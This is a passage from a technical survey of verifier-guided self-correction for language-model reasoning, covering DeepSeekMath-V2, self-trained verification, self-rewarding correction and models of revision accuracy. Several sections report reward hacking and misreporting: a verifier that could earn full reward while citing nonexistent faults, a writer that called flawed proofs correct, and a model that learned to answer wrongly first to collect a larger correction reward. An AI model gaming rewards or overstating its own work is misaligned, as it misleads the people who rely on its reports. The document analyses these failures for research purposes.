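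| Step | Score | Share of tokens masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 168 pencils in all | 0.96 | 1% |
| 2. 150 pencils to share | 0.93 | 1% |
| 3. 150 ÷ 6 = 30 | 0.31 | 33% |
| 4. 30 − 4 = 26 | 0.28 | 44% |
| 5. The answer is 26 | 0.22 | 80% |

The step that contains the error keeps two thirds of its tokens, possibly including the wrong number. When scores continue to fall after an error, this rule therefore focuses more on the steps that follow from the error than on the step that contains it. The rule works better if the scorer gives only the faulty block a low score. In the published example, the model had calculated $2\pi/\pi$ as 3. The program masked most of the calculation but kept the formula before it, and the model then gave the correct answer, 2.

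Mounier and Ideahpour tested the method on 127 problems from MATH500:

| Method | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA without revision | 37 | 29.1% |
| R3, reviewing every 4 blocks | 42 | 33.1% |
| R3, reviewing every 5 blocks | 44 | 34.6% |
| R3, reviewing every 8 blocks | 54 | 42.5% |
| Best of five candidates at each block | 61 | 48.0% |

In the last row's method, the scorer picks each block before the model writes the next, as in the step-by-step procedure from the ten-step calculation. It solved seven more problems than the best version of R3, but there were too few problems for that difference to be reliable.

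The paper presents R3 as far more efficient, with 2 to 4 scorer calls per problem instead of 80, but the two counts aren't comparable. One R3 call covers a whole batch of blocks, while the baseline's count treats every candidate block as a separate call. If R3 reviews every eight blocks and revises both times, it scores 16 original blocks and 80 candidate blocks, or 96 in total, compared with the baseline's 80. If it never revises, it scores only 16. How much scoring R3 avoids therefore depends on how often it revises. Revisions are probably frequent, because the threshold is as high as 0.8 and the model is right less than a third of the time.

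Later methods decide token by token what to mask again. *BackPlay* (2026) adds a small component that estimates how likely each token is to be wrong. *BackPlay* masks only tokens whose estimated chance of error is above a threshold, up to a fixed number per round, and waits between rounds so that new text can provide more context. It also has a rule against repeatedly masking a token that the model keeps restoring.

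*ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy with about 0.3 million parameters to choose which tokens a diffusion model should fill in, keep or mask again. The diffusion model doesn't change. The policy's only reward is a correct final answer, so it isn't trained to recognise errors, and training doesn't require deciding which token is at fault. With LLaDA-8B, the policy outperformed the other masking methods in the comparison at budgets of 4 to 32 model calls on mathematics and 8 to 16 on code.

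## Using a verifier that explains the fault in words

The score of 0.31 for step 3 of the pencil draft shows a writer where to start again but not what went wrong. A verifier that gives written feedback could add that 150 ÷ 6 is 25, not 30, which leaves the writer little to do except redo the subtraction. Written feedback matters more in proofs, because a proof can consist entirely of valid lines and still fail by leaving out a case. No step then deserves a low score, and the writer needs to know which case to add.

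An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) includes feedback that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote about its own solutions. One problem is to count the choices of $a$, $b$ and $c$ from 1 to 5 for which the product $(a+b)(a+c)(b+c)$ is not divisible by 4. The draft's answer was 54, but the correct answer is 48. The model gave the verdict "incorrect", but in its explanation it recalculated the total as 54 and concluded that the draft was right. A useful explanation would have pointed out that the three sums add up to $2(a+b+c)$, which is even, so they can't all be odd. The draft should have counted the cases in which exactly one sum is even and that sum is not a multiple of 4.

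Training a verifier only on its verdicts doesn't stop it from giving wrong explanations, because it receives the same reward whatever reason it gives. DeepSeek addressed this by training a second model to check the explanations, while Wu and Raghunathan showed the verifier a correct solution during training.

### Rewarding a verifier for real faults

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and judge proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Final answers are a poor way to judge proofs, since many proof problems have none.

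The researchers collected 17,503 problems from contests on the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details;
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap.

The verifier learned to write an analysis of the faults followed by one of these scores. Its training used reinforcement learning, in which each output earns a number, the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If the experts gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier gave it $s'$, the reward was

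$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as the output had the required format.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because of a gap in its last paragraph. A verifier that also gives 0, but cites a division by zero that doesn't occur in the proof, still earns the full reward of 1.

To close the loophole, mathematicians scored a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, by whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these marks. The verifier's reward then became a product:

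$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

If the meta-verifier gives the nonexistent division by zero a mark of 0, the whole reward is now 0. A verifier that finds the real gap but rates it as minor, scoring the proof 0.5, earns 0.5. The verifier therefore earns more for finding the real fault and getting the score slightly wrong than for giving the right score for a false reason.

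On proofs held back from training, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its predicted scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave the quality scores, and the verifier was trained to raise them, so mathematicians might have found a smaller gain.

#### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the writer improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to mark its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated checks. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier examines that analysis several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of these examinations confirm it. If enough valid analyses give the proof the lowest score it received, that score becomes the label. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the reported faults, the label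 is 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgment.

The method relies on a reported fault being easier to confirm than to find. A verifier that detects a subtle error only one time in five can still label it correctly, because it has an 83% chance of detecting the error at least once in eight independent analyses and then only has to confirm it.

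### Training the writer to assess itself

The next stage trained the writer, with the verifier's score as its reward. When Shao and colleagues asked this writer to produce a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found faults. They therefore had it add a self-assessment in the verifier's format and rewarded both parts:

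$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z)$$

Here $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ measures the self-assessment, by multiplying its closeness to the verifier's score by the meta-verification mark for its analysis. With a perfect mark for the analysis, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
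| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that writes a flawed proof gets a higher reward for reporting the flaw than for claiming success, but a correct proof still gets about four times the reward of a flawed proof reported honestly. The best policy is therefore to look for faults and repair them before finishing, so the correction loop runs within the model's own reasoning.

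### Refinement and search in DeepSeekMath-V2

On hard problems, the writer can reach the 128,000-token limit before it has fixed every fault it has found. In sequential refinement, the program gives the writer its last proof and self-assessment and asks for a better version. It stops when the writer gives itself a score of 1 or after eight attempts in total.

Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlist, running 32 separate threads per problem. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially with the number of attempts. For each problem, the proof the writer had scored highest was also much better than the average of the 32. Both results rely on the trained verifier's own judgments, decided by majority vote over 32 analyses.

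For the hardest problems they ran a larger search, in which one model does all the writing and checking:

1. Write 64 proofs and analyse each one 64 times.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. Pair each proof with eight of its analyses, chosen at random but with priority for those that report faults.
4. Write one revision for each pair and add the revisions to the pool.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a proof passes all 64 analyses, or for at most 16 rounds.

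One round produces 512 revisions. If each also receives 64 analyses, a single problem requires 32,768 analyses per round and more than half a million over 16 rounds.

Requiring 64 passes out of 64 makes it hard for flawed proofs to pass, but it can also block correct ones. If each analysis had only a 10% chance of catching the error in a flawed proof, and the analyses were independent, the proof would pass about once in 850 attempts. The analyses all come from the same model, so errors that it regularly misses will pass more often. A correct proof fails if any analysis reports a fault that isn't there. If each analysis does this 5% of the time, only 4% of correct proofs pass. At 1%, 53% pass. The search would therefore be almost useless with a verifier that often reports nonexistent faults, so the meta-verifier is important at inference time as well as in training.

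#### Results and who graded them

| Test | Result | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025, 6 problems | 5 solved, 83.3% of the points | Mathematicians |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024, 6 problems | 4 solved and 1 in part, 73.8% | Mathematicians |
| Putnam 2024, 12 problems | 11 solved and 1 with minor errors, 118 of 120 points | Mathematicians |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
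| 91 in-house problems, one attempt | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own verifier |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | Better proofs with more refinement | Its own verifier |

The IMO and CMO results were at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest, the best human score that year was 90. When the search failed to solve a problem, the model usually identified real faults in its own proof. For every problem it solved completely, the proof passed every check.

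The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence because only DeepSeek's proof-writing model was trained to satisfy the verifier that did the grading. The contest results don't have this weakness, but they don't show how much of the success came from revising proofs and how much from generating many of them.

*MaxProof*, a later system from MiniMax, combines the company's M3 model with a trained verifier, revision and a search over many proofs. According to Engineer's Codex, the search raised M3's score on IMO 2025 from 27 to 35 of 42 points, and on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad from 26 to 36. The lower scores come from a single attempt, not from an equally large set of independent proofs. MiniMax made the verifier deliberately pessimistic, so it discards some good proofs to avoid rewarding bad ones. The analysis by Balcan and colleagues supports that choice, since only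 wrong acceptances lead to wrong answers.

### A verifier that learns from the reference solution

DeepSeek's method needs mathematicians to mark explanations. Wu and Raghunathan avoid this with self-trained verification (STV). It builds on the observation that a model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution but can when it also sees a correct one, because it then has to compare two texts instead of solving the problem.

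They use one model in two roles. The teacher sees the problem $x$, the draft $y$ and a reference solution $y^*$. The student sees only the problem and the draft. Training moves the student's feedback towards the teacher's:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V^*(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\big)\right] + \lambda L_{\text{verdict}}$$

$V_\theta$ and $V^*$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give to each possible piece of feedback, verdict included. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ are by comparing each with their average $M$:

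$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The last term of the loss, $L_{\text{verdict}}$, comes from reinforcement learning that rewards a correct verdict.

In the pencil problem, suppose the student has written "the error is in step" and the step number comes next. The student gives "3" a probability of 0.2. The teacher, whose input includes the reference solution in which each class gets 25 pencils, gives it 0.9. If all other continuations are grouped as one, the divergence is 0.28. It falls to 0.03 if training raises the student's probability to 0.7. After training, the student works without the reference solution.

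The student is trained on text it has written itself, with the teacher supplying the target probabilities. Wu and Raghunathan also tried the simpler method of training the student to imitate feedback written by the teacher, but this did not improve the correction loop. They suggest that a student trained only on the teacher's sentences is never trained to continue from its own, so one unusual phrase can lead it into text unlike any it was trained on.

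#### Twenty rounds on hard problems

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both writer and verifier. They estimated the difficulty of competition problems from DAPO, a public training set, by having the model attempt each one 32 times. Problems it solved less than a fifth of the time formed the Hard set, and problems it never solved in those attempts formed the Hardest set. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 32 attempts 72% of the time, so Qwen3-8B could probably solve some of the Hardest problems if given more attempts.

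They removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, which left about 150 in each set. They then ran 32 separate correction loops on each remaining problem. Each loop ended when the verifier accepted a solution or after 20 rounds.

With an untrained verifier, accuracy soon stopped rising. Three other kinds of training did little better:

- Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone helped marginally.
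- Adding a reward from a second model that graded the feedback, as DeepSeek had done, had little effect. Wu and Raghunathan did not have DeepSeek's meta-verifier and used GPT-5.2 in its place, so this was not an exact repetition.
- Imitating the teacher's written feedback gave no gain.

STV roughly doubled the final accuracy on the Hardest set, to 5.5%. On the Hard set, accuracy reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% for the untrained verifier. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, solved 2.7% of the Hardest set and 17.8% of the Hard set in a single attempt, though a single attempt uses much less compute than 20 rounds.

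The same method gave a larger gain on SciKnowEval, a set of questions from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and verifier | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, STV verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0 | 23.6 |

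If many of these questions have only a few plausible answers, some of this gain could come from rejections alone, because a writer whose answers are repeatedly marked incorrect will eventually try another option. The experiment that separates the effect of verdicts from that of feedback covered only the mathematics problems.

Smaller verifiers also benefited. On the Hard mathematics set, a trained verifier with 4 billion parameters brought the 8B writer to 26.4%, nearly as high as the trained 8B verifier did. One with 1.7 billion parameters brought it to 21.7%, slightly above its score with the untrained 8B model.

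#### How much the words contribute

To isolate the effect of the feedback, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones. Every loop then stopped as soon as the answer was right, and only the text the writer received varied. In the baseline, the writer received only a message that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Feedback from the untrained verifier raised final accuracy on the Hard set by 5.2 points over this baseline, and feedback from the trained verifier raised it by another 3.2 points.

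So even an untrained model's explanations helped more than a bare rejection, despite cases like the one about triples. When each verifier used its own verdicts, the trained one had led by 6.8 points on the same set. About half of that lead may come from better explanations and the rest from better verdicts, though the two effects may not be additive.

Training did not make the explanations reliable. In one problem, a watch loses 2½ minutes a day and shows that 140 hours have passed. The draft calculated the loss from those 140 hours, but the watch is slow, so more than 140 hours have really passed. The trained verifier correctly rejected the draft, but it called the 140-hour figure wrong and then calculated the right value as 140 hours. Only its last sentence, which advised using the actual elapsed time, came near the real fault. In another problem, the draft treated the limit of a sequence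 as the plain average of its first 2,020 terms. The trained verifier identified this mistake exactly, while the untrained one had accepted the answer.

### Revision against new attempts

Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with best-of-N, using the same verifier for both. They matched $r$ rounds of revision with $r+1$ independent answers. Best-of-N returned an answer that the verifier accepted, or a random one if it accepted none. The two methods had the same number of attempts but did not use the same amount of computation, because revision prompts are longer.

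They tested three versions of Qwen3-8B as the writer:

| Writer | Better method |
|---|---|
| Original model | Revision |
| Trained further on first attempts only | Best-of-N |
| Trained further inside the correction loop | Revision |

The exception comes from what the training rewarded. The middle writer was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded a correct first answer, until its accuracy stopped rising. It never saw a draft with criticism attached, so the training didn't teach it to use criticism. Its first attempts became much better, which made each extra sample more useful, but its ability to revise didn't improve as much. A trained verifier improved both methods for all three writers.

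Revision with the STV verifier still raised this writer's accuracy above that of its first attempts, but best-of-N raised it more. Revision may therefore lose its advantage over best-of-N when a developer switches to a writer with better single-attempt scores, even if the loop and the verifier stay the same.

#### Training the writer inside the loop

The last writer in the table started as a copy of the writer trained on first attempts. It then went through verifier-in-the-loop training, where each exercise is a full correction loop with the STV verifier and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The verifier doesn't change during this stage.

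The next table shows accuracy averaged over the Hard and Hardest sets. In prefix training, included for comparison, the writer continues from the first half of a reference solution.

| Training after the first-attempt stage | First attempt | After 20 rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 | 6.7 |
| Prefix training | 29.1 | 38.5 | 9.4 |
| In the loop, writer checks itself | 29.8 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
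| In the loop, STV verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 | 12.1 |

The right-hand column shows that the writer learned to use feedback. Its first attempts also became more accurate, which is more surprising because the reward depended only on the final answer. First-attempt accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest set and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard set. Using the same computation for more of the earlier training brought no gain.

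One possible reason is that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, because every attempt earns the same reward of zero. Feedback turns some of those failures into successes, and training can then reinforce the reasoning behind them. Most of the improvement in first attempts did not require a trained verifier, since the writer gained 6.1 of the 7.5 points when it checked its own work during training. The trained verifier mattered more after 20 rounds, when it added 3.9 points over self-checking.

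Revising many times could in principle make all 32 loops converge on the same wrong answer. With the writer trained in the loop, the chance that at least one of several loops was correct generally rose over the first ten rounds. For larger groups of loops, this chance later declined, and harder problems took more rounds to reach their best results. The limit on rounds should therefore depend on the task's difficulty.

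### One network as writer and verifier

Running a separate verifier requires keeping a second model in memory. Several groups have trained one network to both generate and verify answers, as DeepSeek did in its final model.

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, used separate prompts to have Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer problems, judge its answers and correct them, and kept only useful combinations. Most were either a correct answer with a verdict of "correct" or a wrong answer with a verdict of "wrong" and a successful correction. In a third kind, the model mistakenly judged a correct answer "wrong" but still ended with a correct answer, which teaches it not to abandon a good answer after misjudging it. After training on 32,000 such sequences, the model could answer, check and revise in a single response. Reinforcement learning on the final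 answer then improved it further.

Prompting the base model to correct its own answers lowered its accuracy on MATH500 from 65.4% to 51.4%. The fully trained model rose from 75.8% on its first answers to 80.2% after checking them, because it corrected 4.8% of all answers and changed only 0.4% from right to wrong. The same base model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once scored 79.4%, less than a point below the fully trained model. The gap between the two was 4 to 5 points on two harder tests, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

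This model is safe mainly because it rarely revises. On MATH500 it flagged only 47.6% of its wrong answers (the detection rate in the break-even formula) and 1.4% of its correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Its repair rate was roughly 42%. On Minerva Math it flagged only about a third of its wrong answers.

Xiong and colleagues used Llama-3 models to compare the built-in verifier with a separate outcome reward model trained on the same data. The separate model caught 88.4% of wrong answers on MATH, while the built-in one caught 76.4%. The final accuracies were similar, at 39.2% and 40.3%, partly because the self-checking model wrote slightly better first answers. That model would have reached 46.8% with perfect verdicts.

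They also combined this kind of correction with majority voting. On MATH, a self-correcting Llama-3-8B reached 42.8% with an average of 26.4 samples, while ordinary voting reached 40.4% with 64 samples. The extra training also raised the accuracy of the model's first answers from 20.7% to 23.3%, which may account for part of the lead.

Such rewards can easily go wrong. To encourage more correction, Xiong and colleagues gave a reward of 1.5 when the model turned a wrong first answer into a right one, and 1 for any other correct final answer. After 150 training steps, only 18.6% of first answers on MATH500 were correct, but 77.6% of final answers were. The model had learned to answer wrongly at first to get the larger reward. DeepSeek's formula doesn't create this incentive, because a failed proof gets a much lower reward than a correct one, even when the model reports the failure honestly.

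*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reduces the verdict to a single token. It trains small Llama models to end each answer with either the usual end-of-text marker or a special marker that starts a revision. The model does not explain what is wrong with the answer. The probability of the end marker also serves as a confidence score, which the program can use to weight votes.

ReVISE trains the model in two stages, first to choose the right marker and then to follow a wrong answer with a correct solution. A 1B model trained this way scored 28.1% on GSM8K, compared with 22.6% when it learned both at once and 26.2% when it was fine-tuned on its own correct solutions. On MATH-500, an 8B model scored 33.6% with ReVISE and 30.8% when fine-tuned on its own correct solutions.

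Lee and colleagues also tested whether the revisions used the draft. In the control, the model discarded a flagged answer and wrote a new one from the question alone. Revision did better on both GSM8K and MATH. The comparison is not quite even, because the new answers were sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.7, while the revisions always took the most probable token.

### The loop in research mathematics

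*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that applies the same loop to open problems. The agent runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that spends extra computation on reasoning, and can search the web for published results.

*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) includes a diagram of how Aletheia's verifier handles solutions. It passes a correct solution to the output, sends one that needs minor repairs to a reviser, and sends one with a critical flaw back to the generator for a fresh start. A written diagnosis makes this choice possible, since a low score alone doesn't show whether a solution is missing a detail or takes a hopeless approach. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, which saves mathematicians from reading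 proofs that don't work.

The Decoder reported that Aletheia scored 95.1% on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench, compared with 65.7% for the July 2025 version of Deep Think. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems in a set of PhD-level exercises. Web search reduced invented references, but the agent sometimes misstated what a real paper contained. A verifier that checks only whether a cited paper exists would miss this kind of error.

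Aletheia's results include a paper it wrote without human intervention on eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry. Feng and colleagues also ran it on 700 open problems from a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved four autonomously. *First Proof*, a set of ten lemmas that mathematicians took from their unpublished research, is a cleaner test. Most assessors accepted Aletheia's proofs for six of the ten, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

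The Erdős study also shows that a verifier can explain faults in words and still accept many flawed solutions. *agentic strategy design for math proofs* reports that 200 candidate solutions in that study passed the AI verifier, but fewer than a third (63) were technically correct, and only 13 of those meaningfully answered the intended question. The other 50 correct solutions answered a misread version of the problem. If the writer and verifier misinterpret a question in the same way, checking the argument against that interpretation will not expose the error.

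*QED* (2026), an open-source program for proving research-level results, did much better in a smaller trial. It uses separate agents for writing and checking proofs so that the verifier does not work from the writer's reasoning. In one configuration based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists confirmed all 17. With so few acceptances, the true error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16%. The trial also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

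Formal proofs avoid the need to trust a verifier's reading of an argument. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten open problems, each with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. Lean can't determine whether the formal statement expresses the question mathematicians meant to ask, so a human or another model still has to catch the kind of misreading that spoiled 50 of Aletheia's Erdős solutions.

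## Accepting revisions and stopping when the scorer makes mistakes

After each revision, the program holds two versions of an answer and can't be sure which is better. It can:

- always keep the newest version;
- keep the version that the scorer rates higher;
- generate several versions and vote over all of them;
- stop at the first version that the scorer accepts.

Always keeping the newest version discards correct answers. Snell and colleagues trained PaLM 2 to revise its answers to MATH problems, using examples in which up to four wrong answers preceded a correct one. They favoured wrong answers that resembled the correct one, so that the model would learn to edit an answer instead of ignoring it. None of these examples included a correct answer among the earlier ones, and when the model revised its own answers in a chain, it turned about 38% of the correct ones into wrong ones. Accuracy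 still rose slowly along the chain, which can happen if most answers are wrong. At 20% accuracy, for example, fixing a tenth of the wrong answers makes up for breaking 38% of the correct ones. Snell and colleagues therefore returned the winner of a vote over the chain, or the answer that a verifier scored highest, instead of the last one.

The same loss occurs in code repair. In an experiment in *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), an agent had to revise each program three times, even if it already worked. When the agent was given up-to-date error traces, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. Since 85.3% had been correct at some point, the agent found a working patch and then lost it in 16% of cases. *HTMLCure* (2026), a method for repairing interactive web pages, avoids this by running every version in a browser and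 returning the best one. Pages that start out good are often at their best before any edit or after the first few.

### What repeated rounds do to accuracy

Let $R$ be the share of all wrong answers that one round corrects, and $D$ the share of all correct answers that it spoils. In the one-round formula, these are $tr$ and $fb$. If both stay constant and the program always keeps the newest version, the accuracy $p_k$ after $k$ rounds follows

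$$p_{k+1} = p_k(1-D) + (1-p_k)R$$

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage cancel out, at

$$L = \frac{R}{R+D}, \qquad p_k = L + (1-R-D)^k\,(p_0 - L)$$

The earlier example had $R=0.24$ and $D=0.06$, so accuracy approaches a limit of 80%, and each round closes 30% of the gap. A writer that starts at 70% rises to 73.0% and then 75.1%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.0% and then 84.9%. The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so enough rounds erase the advantage of good first drafts. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

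Comparing scores before accepting a revision lowers both rates. Suppose that when only one of two versions is correct, the scorer rates it higher 80% of the time. The loop then keeps 80% of the repairs and 20% of the damage, so $R$ becomes 0.192 and $D$ becomes 0.012. The limit rises to 94%, and the writer that started at 90% gains 0.8 points in the first round instead of losing 3.

### Tests of the model

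Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equations and tested them with eight models on eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The measured accuracy followed the predictions closely. For Llama-3-8B, the rates stayed nearly constant from round to round, and accuracy approached the same value whether the researchers set it to start at 0%, 100% or a level in between. The models received only the question and their last answer, with no outside score, so the results don't show that the rates stay constant in a loop with a scorer.

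*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted limits with the accuracy that a 7B reasoning model reached on five mathematics tests. The average error was 2.88 points, but it was at most 0.1 on three of the tests, so it must have averaged about 7 on the other two. The close matches may be partly automatic. Once a loop has levelled off, about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the rates of these changes, if counted from that run, will reproduce its average accuracy whatever the underlying process. Wang and colleagues appear to have counted their rates this way.

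Rates also differ between questions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, ran an 8B model for up to 80 rounds on contest problems it usually failed. On two problems, accuracy quickly settled at a high level. On two others, it settled just as quickly, but many answers were still wrong. On a fifth, it was still rising slowly at the end.

Such differences make the average repair rate fall over time because the easy errors disappear first, so a forecast based on one round's rate is too optimistic. Suppose 300 answers are wrong, and each round repairs 44% of the remaining errors in one half and 4% in the other. The average is 24% in the first round. Ignoring damage, 84 of the easier errors and 144 of the harder ones remain, so the average falls to 19% in the second round and 14% in the third.

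The constant-rate model also assumes that the scorer checks every answer again in each round, but in the basic loop an answer leaves the first time the trigger does not fire. The next table compares the two cases using the rates from the earlier example ($t=0.80$, $f=0.15$, $r=0.30$, $b=0.40$). It assumes that the scorer is as reliable on revisions as on first drafts.

| Round | Start 70%, new verdict each round | Start 70%, accepted answers leave | Start 90%, new verdict each round | Start 90%, accepted answers leave |
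|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| 2 | 75.1 | 77.2 | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| 3 | 76.6 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 90.4 |
| Limit | 80.0 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 92.5 |

When the writer starts at 90% accuracy, the first round lowers accuracy, as before. By the second round, most of the correct answers have left the loop, and out of every thousand drafts the trigger flags 88 wrong answers and only about 16 correct ones, so further rounds more than make up the loss. This result depends entirely on the assumption about revisions. If the scorer accepts 60% of wrong revisions instead of 20%, the limits fall to 75.6% for the weaker writer and 88.1% for the stronger one, which would have done better without the loop.

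### The ceiling on stopping at the first acceptance

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate of independent attempts when the scorer makes mistakes. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, and the scorer accepts a share $a_c$ of correct attempts and $a_w$ of wrong ones. The probability of acceptance is

$$s = p\,a_c + (1-p)\,a_w$$

With $p=0.2$, $a_c=0.9$ and $a_w=0.1$, an attempt has an 18% chance of being correct and accepted, an 8% chance of being wrong and accepted, and a 74% chance of being rejected. The program tries again only after a rejection, so whenever it does stop, its answer is correct with probability 0.18/0.26, or 69%. Multiplying by the chance of at least one acceptance in $N$ attempts gives

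$$S_N = \frac{p\,a_c}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

| Attempts | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 69% |

More attempts never raise the success rate above 69%, although a correct answer is almost certainly among the first 16. The formula counts a run as a failure if no attempt is accepted. Iyengar derives the formula for a program that picks at random among all accepted attempts, but taking the first accepted one gives the same success rate. In his simulations with coding problems, stopping at the first accepted attempt saved 5 to 25% of the computation.

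False acceptances lower the ceiling more than false rejections do. Halving the false acceptance rate to 0.05 raises the ceiling to 82%, while halving the false rejection rate to 0.05 raises it only to 70%. The ceiling is also much lower on hard problems. With $p=0.02$ and the original scorer, coverage reaches 73% after 64 attempts, but success stays at 16%.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach an equivalent result. The expected number of attempts until an acceptance is $1/s$, or 3.8 in the example. In the notation used here, the gain over a single unchecked attempt is

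$$\frac{p\,a_c}{s} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a_c-a_w)}{s}$$

so it disappears if the scorer accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

Many reward models come close to that on hard problems. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examined stored scores for Llama-3.1-8B's answers. On the hardest questions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, nine reward models separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. On hard MATH problems, only a Qwen process reward model was clearly informative. With its threshold set to accept 5% of wrong answers, the Qwen model accepted 54% of right ones. At 1%, it accepted only 15%. Llama-3.1-8B solved these MATH problems 13% of the time on average. For a problem with exactly that success rate, the stricter threshold would raise the accuracy ceiling from 62% to 69%, but it would also raise the expected number of attempts from 9 to 35.

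A strict threshold also needs a fallback for when nothing passes. On a set of software bugs, Iyengar found that discarding every patch with a score below 0.5 lowered the single-attempt success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct and the program had nothing to replace them with. A correction loop can return its highest-scoring version instead of nothing.

When a system returns the highest-scoring answer instead of accepting answers above a threshold, its accuracy depends on how reliable the scorer is at the very top of the scale rather than on average among accepted answers. Either method may work better. In Iyengar's data, choosing by a score that combined many reward models and judges reached 86 to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for accepting answers on a judge's verdict. On GPQA, choosing by the combined score reached only about 43%, below the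 46 to 49% from accepting answers on a single judge's verdict.

### When the attempts are revisions of each other

The formula assumes that attempts on a problem are independent and have the same acceptance rates. Revisions break both assumptions. A revision can inherit a wrong step from the draft, and a scorer that missed this step once will probably miss it again. The model writing the revision also receives the scorer's feedback, so it may remove what the scorer flagged and leave the real error. Bae explicitly excludes retries with feedback from his independence model.

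A correction loop can therefore exceed the 69% ceiling, because good feedback can raise $p$ from round to round. If feedback instead makes wrong answers more likely to be accepted, late acceptances are less reliable than early ones. With $p$ still at 0.2 and a false acceptance rate that has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, only 43% of newly accepted answers are correct.

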